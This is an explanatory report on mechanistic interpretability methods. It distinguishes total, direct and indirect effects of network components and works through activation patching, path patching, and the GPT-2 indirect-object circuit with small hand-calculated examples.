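# Which parts of a neural network produce a behaviour: direct influence, total influence and causal relevance

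## Components, interventions and three kinds of effect

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains the behaviour of neural networks through their internal parts. A neural network takes in numbers that represent the input and transforms them in stages, the last of which produces the output. Researchers can read every intermediate number, but reading alone does not show which of them the output depends on. So they intervene by overwriting what one part produces, running the rest of the calculation, and measuring how much the output changes. If it changes, they treat the part as contributing to the behaviour.

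The share of a behaviour that an experimenter attributes to one part of a network depends on what else they allow to change. Later parts take the outputs of earlier ones as inputs, so a change early in the network usually reaches the output along many routes. The experimenter can let every later part recompute, or hold the later parts at their old values so that the change reaches the output by a single route. The two methods can give effects that differ in size and even in sign.

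This difficulty predates interpretability research. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), the computer scientist Judea Pearl discusses an example that Hesslow had published in 1976. A birth-control pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself makes thrombosis more likely. The pill therefore raises the risk by one route and lowers it by another, and its total effect depends on how likely the women taking it would otherwise be to become pregnant. Pearl wrote his definitions of direct and indirect effects with medicine, law and policy in mind, and interpretability researchers have since adopted them.

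### A transformer as a graph of components

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, a 2020 model, has 96. How the layers connect is important for studying causes. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total, which is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, the "residual stream". The stream does no processing of its own. Every layer takes its input from the stream, so a late layer can use what an early layer produced, however many layers lie between them.

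A layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between token positions. At a given position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of the residual stream at those positions, transforms it linearly and adds the result to the stream at its own position. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", for instance, a head at "in" might bring over information from "Tower". The heads of one layer run in parallel. Elhage and colleagues show that the usual formula, which stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, equals a sum with one term per head. A researcher can therefore change one head's term without changing the others in that layer. The MLP is a small network that processes each position separately. The individual numbers inside it are called neurons.

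After the last layer the network rescales the final vector by a measure of its size, a step known as normalisation, and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding. This gives one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token as the next one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write this down for the model they study, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Slightly simplified, with z(l) for the residual stream after layer l and L for the last layer:

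z(l) = z(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

logits = Norm(z(L)) · U

If we substitute the first line into itself repeatedly, the final stream becomes a sum with one term for each component. Apart from the scale factor in the normalisation, the logits are then also a sum of separate contributions. Much of what follows depends on this.

McGrath and colleagues treat the network as a structural causal model. Such a model has outside variables, whose values come from elsewhere, and inner variables, each computed by a function from the values of other variables, called its parents. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to its child. In a language model, the prompt is the outside variable, the components' outputs are the inner variables, and the functions are the network's own operations, so the graph of the computation is also the causal graph. McGrath and colleagues claim only that an experimenter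 can study the network with the tools people use for any other causal system. They explicitly do not claim that it contains a causal model of the world or reasons about causes.

Causal tools work unusually well on neural networks. In medicine or economics the causal model is a conjecture, but a researcher studying a network has every parameter, can read all the variables at once and can repeat a run exactly with one thing changed. The researcher has all this access without knowing what the variables mean.

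The residual stream makes the graph dense. Each component has an arrow to the later components that take their input from the stream, and at the last token position it also has an arrow directly to the output. Components at earlier positions lack this direct arrow because what they add stays in that position's stream until an attention head carries it to another position. They can therefore affect the next token only through other components.

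Researchers choose what counts as a component. In their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) use the word mainly for neurons and attention heads, and discuss whole layers and directions in activation space as alternatives. McGrath and colleagues use whole layers, which they grant is probably too coarse. This choice affects which influences count as direct. Pearl defines a direct effect as one that no other variable in the model mediates, so an influence that looks direct in a coarse graph may pass through a variable that a finer graph would show.

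### Behaviour measures, ablation and activation patching

A language model's output consists of one logit for each of tens of thousands of tokens. Measuring a component's contribution to a behaviour requires a single number that represents the behaviour, called the behaviour measure. A common choice is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. McGrath and colleagues use the logit of the most likely token minus the average logit over the vocabulary. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), an early application of Pearl's ideas to language models, the behaviour is gender bias. The model continues a prompt such as "The nurse said that", and the measure compares the probabilities of two gendered continuations.

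An intervention sets a component to a chosen value regardless of its inputs. In the graph, this removes the arrows that lead into the component and keeps the arrows that lead out of it. The usual notation is do(A = a'), read as "make A equal to a'".

Ablation is an intervention meant to remove a component's contribution. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that researchers do this in several ways. Some replace the component's output with zeros. Others use its average output over a dataset, which erases whatever was particular to the prompt, or its output on a different prompt. The paper credits Chan and colleagues with the argument for using a different prompt, which is that zeros and averages push the network into states too far from any that real inputs produce. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) warn in the published version of their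 survey, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, that the choice of replacement value strongly affects which components turn out to matter.

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run. *PatchLens* (2026), a system that presents interpretability methods to non-experts, illustrates it with three forward passes, which are complete runs of the network from input to output. The clean run, on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", gives "Paris", and the reference run, on "The Colosseum is in", gives "Rome". The third pass runs the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites the activation at one layer and one position with the value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", the activation carried some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. In practice, researchers repeat this over all layers and positions and many pairs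 of prompts.

Patching also works the other way, by putting a value from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run. The two directions are called denoising and noising, and they can give different results. The examples below put reference values into the clean run.

In either direction, the network recomputes everything after the patched point. This determines which effect the experiment measures, though descriptions of the method often omit it.

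### Total, direct and indirect effects of a component

For a given component, let a be its output in the clean run and a' the replacement. Let M be everything between the component and the network's output, with M(a) its values in the clean run and M(a') its values when recomputed with the component's output set to a'. The prompt stays the same throughout. The behaviour measure Y has two arguments, what the component sends directly to the network's output and what the intermediates send. In the clean run it is Y(a, M(a)).

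total effect = Y(a', M(a')) − Y(a, M(a))

direct effect = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a))

indirect effect = Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a, M(a))

The total effect is the easiest to obtain. The experimenter overwrites the component and lets the run finish. This is an ordinary ablation experiment, and McGrath and colleagues confirm by substitution into the definition that its result is a total effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) likewise notes that ablation captures both what a component adds to the output and what it supplies to later components. If no later component depends on the ablated one, its total and direct effects are equal.

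To measure the direct effect, the experimenter freezes the intermediates at their clean values and changes only what the component sends directly to the output. Pearl illustrates this with an American court ruling that the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same had the employee been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same". This comparison holds the employee's qualifications fixed, even if race or sex had some influence on them.

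The direct effect is easy to compute in a transformer because the final stream is a sum. One can subtract a from the final stream of the clean run and add a', leaving the outputs of later components unchanged. *Successor Heads* (2023) computes direct effects this way for attention heads that help a model go from one item of an ordered series to the next, such as from "Monday" to "Tuesday". It found that the direct effect was the largest one, with some evidence that what later components do with the head's output matters little for the task. McGrath and colleagues simplify the calculation further. If one also holds the scale factor of the normalisation at its clean value, the direct effect is the logits that a' yields on its own minus those that a yields. The "logit lens" applies the unembedding to an intermediate vector to show which tokens it promotes. It therefore gives the direct effect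 (up to sign) when it is applied to one component's output and the replacement is zero.

The indirect effect is harder to define, and for a while people doubted that it could have an operational meaning. One can isolate the direct route by holding the intermediates constant, but the direct arrow from component to output has no variable on it that one could hold constant to isolate the indirect route. Pearl solved this by leaving the cause at its original value and giving the intermediates the values they would have had if the cause had changed. In a network, one does this by sending the component's changed value a' to the intermediates and its original value a to the final sum. Path patching extends this method to any chosen route to measure path-specific effects in a network.

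The formula for the indirect effect in *The Hydra Effect* takes the intermediates' values from the other prompt. These generally differ from the values M(a') above, because on the other prompt the intermediates also receive a different input. M(a') better fits the paper's own description of the indirect effect as what flows along all routes except the direct one.

### A network small enough to work by hand

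Let the input x be a single number. Component a passes x on, and component b takes both x and a as inputs. The output y is the sum of a and b, and we use y as the behaviour measure.

a = x

b = 0.7 · x · (1 − a)

y = a + b

Component b is a backup for a. When x is 1, b contributes nothing if a works normally, because the factor (1 − a) is zero, but it contributes 0.7 if an experimenter sets a to 0. When x is 0, both components output 0, so a reference run on this input can supply the replacement value 0 for a.

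In the clean run x = 1, hence a = 1, b = 0 and y = 1. Now replace a by 0:

| Effect of a | a as the output receives it | b | y | Change from the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | 0.7 (recomputed) | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Direct | 0 | 0 (frozen) | 0 | −1 |
| Indirect | 1 | 0.7 (recomputed as if a were 0) | 1.7 | +0.7 |

Component a has a direct effect of −1 and a total effect of −0.3, and both numbers are right. The direct effect is −1 because a supplies the whole output in the clean run. The total effect is only −0.3 because the later component, b, makes up most of the loss when a fails. The indirect effect is positive because b's response raises the output. Calculating it involves an output of 1.7, which comes from a hybrid state where the output still receives a's normal signal but b responds as if a were absent. The intact network never enters this state, and its output doesn't exceed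 1 for either input, 0 or 1.

The response of b is a small example of self-repair, in which later components make up for part of the loss when an earlier one is disabled. McGrath and colleagues use a toy model with the same structure but complete backup. If b had the factor 1 instead of 0.7, setting a to 0 would leave y at 1, so the total effect would be zero while the direct effect would still be −1. *PatchLens* gives a rule of thumb that an unchanged output means the relevant information was somewhere else. This rule fails in the network with complete backup because, before the intervention, a carried everything that reached the output.

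Component b outputs 0 in both the clean run and the reference run, so replacing one value with the other changes nothing, and all three effects of b are zero. Yet b accounts for the whole gap between −0.3 and −1. An experimenter who tests components one at a time on these two inputs would miss this contribution.

### Why the parts need not add up

In the example, the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect (−1 + 0.7 = −0.3). The total effect can be divided between the two routes in this way only if the routes do not interact.

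Two logic gates show how the direct and indirect effects can fail to sum to the total effect. In both, the only intermediate m is a copy of the component, m = a, and a changes from 1 to 0. Suppose first that y is "a AND m", which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The total effect is −1, because both inputs drop to 0. The direct effect is −1, because changing a with m frozen at 1 switches the gate off. The indirect effect is also −1, because changing m with a held at 1 on the direct route switches the gate off too. The direct and indirect effects therefore sum to −2, twice the total effect.

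With "a OR m", which is 1 if at least one input is 1, the total effect is again −1. If a drops to 0 while m is held at 1, y stays at 1, so the direct effect is 0. y also stays at 1 if m drops while a is held at 1, so the indirect effect is 0 too. The two effects sum to 0, although the component completely controls the output.

Someone who measured only direct effects would judge the component decisive in the AND gate and irrelevant in the OR gate. The component's total effect is the same in both gates, so measuring it alone would not distinguish them.

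The mismatch has an exact size. Subtract the direct and the indirect effect from the total, and what remains is

Y(a', M(a')) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a, M(a)).

This is an interaction term, which measures how much the effect of one route depends on the state of the other. It is +1 for the AND gate and −1 for the OR gate. It is zero whenever Y is a sum of one part that depends on the component and another that depends on the intermediates. This is the case in the small network, where component b responds nonlinearly to a, since it multiplies x by (1 − a), but the last step is only addition.

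The same reasoning applies to a real transformer if the behaviour measure is a difference of logits and the scale factor of the normalisation stays fixed. The final residual stream is a sum, so a component's direct and indirect effects on the measure then add up to its total effect. They stop adding up if the measure is a probability, even though the network is unchanged. Suppose y in the small network is the logit of the right token minus the logit of the only other candidate. The probability of the right token is then 1/(1 + e^(−y)), which is about 0.731 in the clean run. Setting a to 0 gives a total effect of about −0.063, a direct effect of −0.231 and an indirect effect of +0.114. The direct and indirect effects sum to about −0.117, nearly twice the total.

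Pearl found a relation that holds whether or not the routes interact. In the notation used here:

total(a → a') = direct(a → a') − indirect(a' → a)

The second term on the right concerns the reverse change, from a' to a. The direct effect from a to a' is Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a)). The indirect effect from a' to a keeps the component at a' and moves the intermediates to M(a), so it equals Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a', M(a')). Subtracting this from the direct effect cancels the hybrid term Y(a', M(a)) and leaves the total effect, Y(a', M(a')) − Y(a, M(a)).

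To check it on the gates one needs the effects of the reverse change, from 0 to 1:

| Gate | Change in a | Total | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a AND m | 1 → 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| a AND m | 0 → 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| a OR m | 1 → 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| a OR m | 0 → 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

For AND, the direct effect of changing from 1 to 0 is −1 and the indirect effect of changing back is 0, so the total effect is −1 − 0 = −1. For OR, the total is 0 − 1 = −1. In the small network, the indirect effect of changing back from 0 to 1, with x still at 1, is −0.7, so the total is −1 − (−0.7) = −0.3. Because Y is additive here, reversing the change only reverses the sign of the indirect effect, so the total equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect of the original change. Pearl points out that this is always true of linear models.

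The second row of the table matches a medical example in Pearl's paper. A patient takes aspirin if and only if he receives a certain treatment, and the treatment works only with aspirin. Giving him the treatment therefore cures him. But he does not recover if he gets the treatment while his aspirin is kept at its earlier level, which was none, or if he gets the aspirin without the treatment. The total effect is a cure, and both partial effects are zero.

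Pearl uses the patient to distinguish two ways of holding an intermediate fixed. The natural direct effect keeps it at the value it had before the change, and the controlled direct effect sets it to a value the experimenter chooses. For this patient, the natural direct effect of the treatment is zero, while the controlled direct effect with aspirin prescribed is a full cure. Freezing components at their clean values, as in the definitions above, gives natural effects. Freezing the later components at zero, or at their averages, gives controlled effects. In the AND gate, switching a from 1 to 0 has an effect of −1 with m held at its clean value and no effect with m held at 0. In the small network the two kinds of effect are equal, because the output is a sum and a contributes its 1 whatever the value of b.

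Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine. Holding a treated patient's aspirin intake at the level he would have taken untreated requires knowing that level. As Robins and Greenland observed in 1992, this would mean testing the same people both with and without the treatment. But researchers can't return a patient to his earlier state after the first test. The first run doesn't change a network, so a researcher can run the clean prompt, store every activation and run the network again.

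### Whose indirect effect?

So far the component has been treated as the cause. In mediation analysis, the branch of causal inference that Pearl's definitions belong to, the cause is usually an earlier variable, called the treatment. The aim is to measure how much of the treatment's effect on an outcome passes through a variable between them, called the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* applied this scheme to language models, with the change of input as the treatment, the model's output as the outcome, and a neuron or attention head as the mediator. In this usage, the indirect effect is the effect that the change of input has on the output through the component.

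The experiment that measures it is activation patching. Pearl's recipe for an indirect effect leaves the treatment at its original value and gives the mediator the value that it would take under the changed treatment. For a network, this means running the clean prompt with the component's output from the reference prompt. All components after it recompute. But that is also the recipe for the total effect of the component, with the reference run as the source of a'. One experiment and one number thus go under two names:

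indirect effect of the input through a component = total effect of that component

In the small network, changing the input x from 1 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the total effect of the input is −1. To find the input's indirect effect through a, we keep x at 1 and give a the value it has when x = 0. The output is then 0.7, a change of −0.3, which is the same as the total effect of a found earlier. But "indirect effect of a" earlier meant the part of a's influence that passes through b, which was +0.7. A reader who mistakes a reported indirect effect for that quantity will get both the size and the sign wrong.

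| Quantity | What changes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of the input | x, and everything after it | −1 |
| Indirect effect of the input through a (= total effect of a) | a, and everything after it; x stays at 1 | −0.3 |
| Direct effect of the input, around a | x, and everything after it except a, which stays at 1 | 0 |
| Direct effect of a | a as the output receives it; b stays frozen | −1 |
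| Indirect effect of a through b | b only, as if a were 0 | +0.7 |

In the upper half of this table, the two effects (−0.3 and 0) do not sum to the total (−1), although in the lower half they do (−1 and +0.7 give −0.3). Component b multiplies its two inputs, so the input's effect through a depends on its effect along the path that bypasses a. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the effect measured by activation patching in transformers generally includes an interaction of this kind. The residual stream always carries some information around the patched component, and later nonlinear operations combine it with the component's output. Additivity at the network's last step does not remove the interaction, because the two streams of information meet earlier.

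The input's indirect effect equals the component's total effect only if some other input produces the replacement value. When a researcher ablates a component by setting it to zero, the result is still a total effect of the component, but it may not be the indirect effect of any change of prompt. Vaidvanathan and colleagues make the corresponding point about averages, which no single input produces.

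Even the phrase "natural indirect effect" has two senses, as a footnote of theirs explains. Pearl keeps the input at its baseline value and changes the mediator. VanderWeele, following Robins and Greenland, calls that the pure indirect effect, and uses "natural indirect effect" for the comparison in which the input stays at its treatment value. Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele and count the clean prompt as the treatment, so for the small network their natural indirect effect through a is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Pearl's definition gives −0.3 if the clean prompt is the baseline, which differs only in sign. If x = 0 is the baseline, Pearl's indirect effect is 1, because setting a to 1 while keeping x at 0 raises y from 0 to 1. Mueller and colleagues use both signs, subtracting the patched value from the clean one in their equation for the indirect effect and doing the reverse in the caption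 of the figure that illustrates it.

Some papers call the same quantity a direct effect. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that swap a component's activation for its value on another input, and presents the change in output as a measure of the component's "direct causal effect", citing Pearl's paper. In the formal set-up, however, the later variables recompute after the swap, so by Pearl's definitions the swap gives the total effect of the component, or the indirect effect of the input. Applied to a in the small network, the procedure gives −0.3, not −1. Perhaps "direct" here only means that the researchers intervened on the component itself instead of estimating its importance from gradients. The slip doesn't affect the paper's proposed method, which learns a ranking of components by training, but it could mislead someone comparing the scores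 with those from *The Hydra Effect* or *Successor Heads*, where a direct effect is measured with the later components held fixed. Because usage varies, it is safer to go by a paper's procedure than by its label, and in particular to check whether the components after the altered one recomputed.

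## Path patching step by step

Activation patching measures a component's total effect because the model recomputes everything after the patched point. Path patching keeps some of those later components at their original activations, so the replacement value affects the output only along one chosen path. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the procedure in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how the language model GPT-2 small picks the right name to end a sentence. They present it as a generalisation of the earlier mediation analysis of gender bias.

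### The algorithm

The experimenter names a sender (the component whose output changes), a receiver (a later component, or the final residual stream from which the network computes the logits) and a route between them. The measurement takes four runs:

1. Run the network on the clean prompt and store every component's output.
2. Do the same on the reference prompt.
3. Run the clean prompt again, with the sender's reference value in place of its clean one. Freeze everything off the route at its clean value, recompute what lies on the route, and record what the receiver now takes in.
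4. Run the clean prompt once more with the sender back to normal. Give the receiver the recorded input, let everything after it recompute, and measure the behaviour.

In the small network, a = x, b = 0.7 · x · (1 − a) and y = a + b. The clean input is x = 1 and the reference input is x = 0. For the direct route from a to the output, the receiver is the final sum. In the third run, a sends 0 and b stays frozen at its clean value, which is also 0, so y falls from 1 to 0. Nothing comes after the sum, so the fourth run gives the same result.

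For the route through b, the receiver is b. In the third run, b receives x = 1 and a = 0. In the fourth run, a adds its normal value of 1 to the sum, while b uses that recorded input and gives 0.7 · 1 · (1 − 0) = 0.7. The output is 1.7, a change of +0.7.

These equal the direct and indirect effects found earlier for a, because a has only two routes to the output. An early head in a real transformer has many routes, so the choice of receiver determines which part of its indirect effect is measured.

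We need the third run to find the value b takes when a has changed and x has not. If we copied b's value from the reference run instead, the effect would come out as zero, because x is 0 in that run and so b is 0 too. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, therefore call path patching a "recursive" interchange intervention. An ordinary interchange intervention fixes a variable at the value it has on another input, whereas a recursive one may fix it at a value produced by an earlier intervention.

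If the receiver is in the middle of the network, the fourth run lets everything after it respond. The measurement then covers only one route to the receiver but every route from the receiver to the output. Wang and colleagues describe one such experiment as testing a head's direct effect on the receiver by measuring the head's indirect effect on the logits.

### A separate copy for every path

The four runs work for one sender and one receiver or group of receivers. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) defines the effect of any set of paths through any computational graph. (The paper calls the clean input the "reference" and the reference input the "counterfactual"; this report keeps its own terms.) Wherever several components use a node's output, the method gives each component its own copy of the node and of everything that feeds into it.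 Repeating this back to the input turns the graph into a tree with one copy of the input for each path. An experimenter can then give the reference input to some paths and the clean input to the others.

The small network has three paths from x to y. Writing a separate x for each gives

y = x₁ + 0.7 · x₂ · (1 − x₃)

where x₁ belongs to the path x → a → y, x₂ to x → b → y, and x₃ to x → a → b → y. If all three are equal, this is the original network.

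| Paths that get the reference input | x₁, x₂, x₃ | y | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x → a → y | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | −1 |
| x → b → y | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x → a → b → y | 1, 1, 0 | 1.7 | +0.7 |
| both paths through a | 0, 1, 0 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| both paths through b | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −1 |

The row for both paths through *a* gives the total effect of *a*. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that their definition exactly matches a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect.

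Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use path patching mainly to test hypotheses. A researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter and gives all the others the reference input. If the list is right, the output should not change. In the small network, the hypothesis that only x → a → y matters passes perfectly, because y stays at 1. If the researcher adds x → b → y to the list, only x → a → b → y still gets the reference input, and the longer list fails because y jumps to 1.7. The shorter list passed because the two paths through b cancel when they change together. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts such sets of paths as unimportant, and that a pass shows the listed paths are sufficient, not that the list is complete. For example, if a network decided by majority vote among identical parts, a list containing any majority of them would pass.

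The test is still demanding. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied it to induction, the tendency of language models to continue a repeated sequence. After "[A][B] … [A]", the model predicts [B]. The standard explanation, from Elhage and colleagues, involves two kinds of head. An early head records at [B] that [A] came just before, and a later "induction head" at the second [A] finds this record and copies [B]. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues listed the paths in this explanation for a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. They scored the list on a scale where 0% means it does no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter. It scored 28.2%. They raised the score to 73.5% by adding routes through other first-layer heads, matches on longer sequences, and one head's tendency to repeat earlier words whether or not the sequence recurs. A list of components would hardly have exposed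 the gap, since the model's two induction heads appear in both explanations and only the routes into them differ.

### What a network allows and ordinary data do not

The path x → a → b → y requires a to have two values at once, 0 where it feeds b and 1 where it feeds the sum. In causal inference this is the recanting witness problem, named after a witness who gives one account and then withdraws it. Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, attribute the criterion to work by Avin and colleagues from 2005. Suppose X affects A, and A affects Y both directly and through M. We want the effect of X along X → A → Y alone, but A also lies on the excluded path X → A → M → Y. So Y has to receive the value A takes after X changes, while M receives the value A had before.

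Even data from perfect experiments cannot determine such an effect. Let M copy A, and let Y be 1 if the values it receives from A and M agree, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in one population X has no influence on A, and half the people have A = 1. In a second population, changing X flips A in everybody, and half the people start with A = 1. An experimenter who varies X finds in both populations that A splits evenly whatever X is, and that Y is always 1. Yet the effect along X → A → Y is 0 in the first population and −1 in the second, where Y receives the new value from A and the old one from M. To tell the populations apart, one would have to see the same person under both values of X with everything else unchanged.

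Gong and Zhu propose a different definition, in which the changed value of A is drawn independently instead of taken from the same individual. In the example, this definition gives −1/2 in both populations, because a value drawn from someone else matches the individual's own value half the time. We can determine this number from data, but it no longer describes what happens within any one person.

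For a network run on a fixed prompt, the problem doesn't arise and the remedy isn't needed, because the researcher can store both values of a and send each where the definition requires.

A drawback is that the network enters a state that no input produces. In the small network, if x has the same value throughout, the output is x + 0.7 · x · (1 − x). This never exceeds about 1.03, so no value of x gives 1.7. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues expect values from a similar prompt to keep a network closer to its normal states than random noise does. That is plausible for each value on its own, but the combination can still be one that no input produces.

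How much this matters depends on where the network combines the values. A sum adds its terms in the same way whether or not they ever occur together, so the direct effect of −1 is fairly reliable. The +0.7 depends on how b responds to x = 1 with a = 0, a combination that never occurs in normal operation. In a trained network, such a number may come from a response that plays no part in the behaviour under study.

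### What counted as direct in the GPT-2 study

In the third run, Wang and colleagues freeze every attention head except the sender at its clean output and let the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute. "Direct" in their paper therefore means "not through another attention head". Influence that passes through MLPs still counts as direct, and so does any change the sender causes in the scale factor that applies to every component's output.

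This choice can change the result. If component b in the small network is an attention head, the procedure freezes it, and the direct effect of a is −1. If b is instead an MLP with the same formula, the procedure recomputes it, and the "direct effect" of a is −0.3, which is the total effect.

The task in their study is to supply the next word of a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, Mary. The behaviour measure is the logit of the right name minus that of the other name. It averages 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the model gives the right name the higher logit on 99.3% of them. The reference prompts keep the sentence pattern but contain three unrelated names, so nothing in them indicates a right answer.

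An attention head forms a query at its own position and compares it with keys at that position and earlier ones. The matches determine which positions the head attends to, and it brings over values from those positions. Queries, keys and values are separate inputs, and each can serve as a receiver. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

Wang and colleagues began at the logits and worked backwards, making the heads they found at one stage the receivers of the next:

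| Receiver | Heads with a marked effect through it | Where these heads attend | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | from the last word to "Mary" | name movers |
| Logits (lowering the right answer) | 10.7, 11.10 | as above | negative name movers |
| Queries of the name movers | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | from the last word to the second "John" | S-inhibition heads (S for subject) |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | 0.1, 3.0 | from the second "John" to the first | duplicate token heads |
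| Values of the S-inhibition heads | 5.5, 6.9 | from the second "John" to the word after the first | induction heads |
| Keys of the induction heads | 2.2, 4.11 | to the preceding word | previous token heads |

Read from the bottom up, the table describes a simple method: detect that "John" has occurred twice, steer attention away from that name, and copy the remaining one. The researchers ran further tests at each stage to check what the heads do. For instance, all three name movers copy the name they attend to in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching the S-inhibition heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

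"Interpretability in the Wild" went back from path patching to ordinary activation patching to test whether the S-inhibition heads pass on which name is repeated or where it stood. It patched in the heads' outputs from prompts where one or both signals were wrong, and let the rest of the network recompute. Reversing the position signal alone took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, and reversing both took it to −3.16. It let the network recompute because name movers in later layers depend on those in earlier ones, and freezing the heads would hide that interaction. These figures therefore measure total effects.

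The circuit has 26 heads, including three weaker heads that act on the keys of the S-inhibition heads and eight backup heads that take over when the name movers fail. When the researchers replaced all other heads with their averages over reference prompts, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, as the circuit implies, repeating both names should cause errors. When an extra sentence repeated the other name, the model rated the wrong name more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated the subject instead.

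The evidence that the circuit is complete is weaker. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The results stayed close when the heads were chosen at random or by type, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the results up to 3.09 apart, nearly the whole original difference. The circuit also omits the MLPs. Disabling any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but disabling all of them after the first layer left the model unable to do the task.

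Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later extended the method to whole sets of paths and let any node be frozen, including MLPs. They also criticised the 87% figure because it compares two averages, so errors in opposite directions on different prompts can cancel. They prefer to measure the discrepancy prompt by prompt. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task to study the prompts on which GPT-2 small fails, about a fifth of them by that paper's count.

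### Cheaper relatives

Path patching needs extra runs for every sender and receiver. If the receiver is the output, one can avoid them by computing the direct effect from the final sum, as before, with the MLPs and the scale factor s of the final normalisation frozen too. For a head with clean output h and reference output h′, the logit difference drops by

(h − h′) · (u_Mary − u_John) / s

where u_Mary and u_John are the columns of the unembedding that belong to the two names. Direct logit attribution is the case h′ = 0. It projects the component's output onto the direction that separates the two answers, and a single run supplies the scores of all components. In the small network a scores 1 and b scores 0, which add up to y.

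Wang and colleagues used this kind of projection, onto one name at a time, to show that the more a name mover attends to a name, the more strongly it writes in that name's direction. They left out the scale factor because their attempts to include it were complicated and made little difference.

Direct logit attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the output. The duplicate token heads act at the second "John", and their output there has no direct connection to the prediction at the last word. The method therefore gives them zero by construction, although they affect the prediction through the S-inhibition heads.

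ACDC, the algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automates the backward search. It starts with the whole graph and goes through the connections from the output towards the input. For each connection, it substitutes the sender's reference value, leaves the sender's other connections alone, and recomputes everything after the receiver. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection, which carries the reference value from then on. Each test measures a path-specific effect, but earlier deletions have altered the network, so the order of the tests can affect the result.

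In the small network, ACDC deletes the connection from b to the output because b is 0 in both runs. Everything that leads into b is then irrelevant, so ACDC deletes that too, leaving only x → a → y. This path correctly describes how the intact network gets from 1 to 0, but it omits the backup.

Gradients take even less compute. The gradient ∂Y/∂a is the rate at which the behaviour measure changes with a, so multiplying it by the planned change (a′ − a) estimates the effect without any patched run. Ordinary gradients run back through every later component, so they estimate the total effect. To estimate the direct effect, one blocks the gradient at the intermediates by treating them as constants, just as path patching freezes them.

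At x = 1, the full gradient of y with respect to a is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the gradient with b blocked is 1. Multiplying each by the change in a, which is −1, gives −0.3 and −1. These are the exact total and direct effects, because everything here is linear in a when x is fixed. If the measure is instead the probability computed from y, the estimates are about −0.059 and −0.197, while the true values are −0.063 and −0.231. The error grows with the size of the change and the curvature of the measure.

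Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use gradient attributions to draw graphs whose units are pieces of weight matrices rather than heads or neurons. They split each weight matrix of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into a sum of very simple matrices, and train the split so that the model needs only a few of these pieces on any input. An arrow between two pieces represents direct influence if the calculation blocks the gradient at all the pieces in between. Otherwise, it also includes influence that passes through them. Many of the pieces in the attention layers span several heads, so blocking gradients at pieces and freezing heads isolate different influences. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that explaining an attribution graph is not enough to explain the network's computation.

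### Telling which effect a study measured

Activation patching and path patching to the output begin with the same substitution, so a methods section should state which later components were frozen and which run their values came from. If it doesn't mention freezing, all later components were probably recomputed, which would make the reported numbers total effects.

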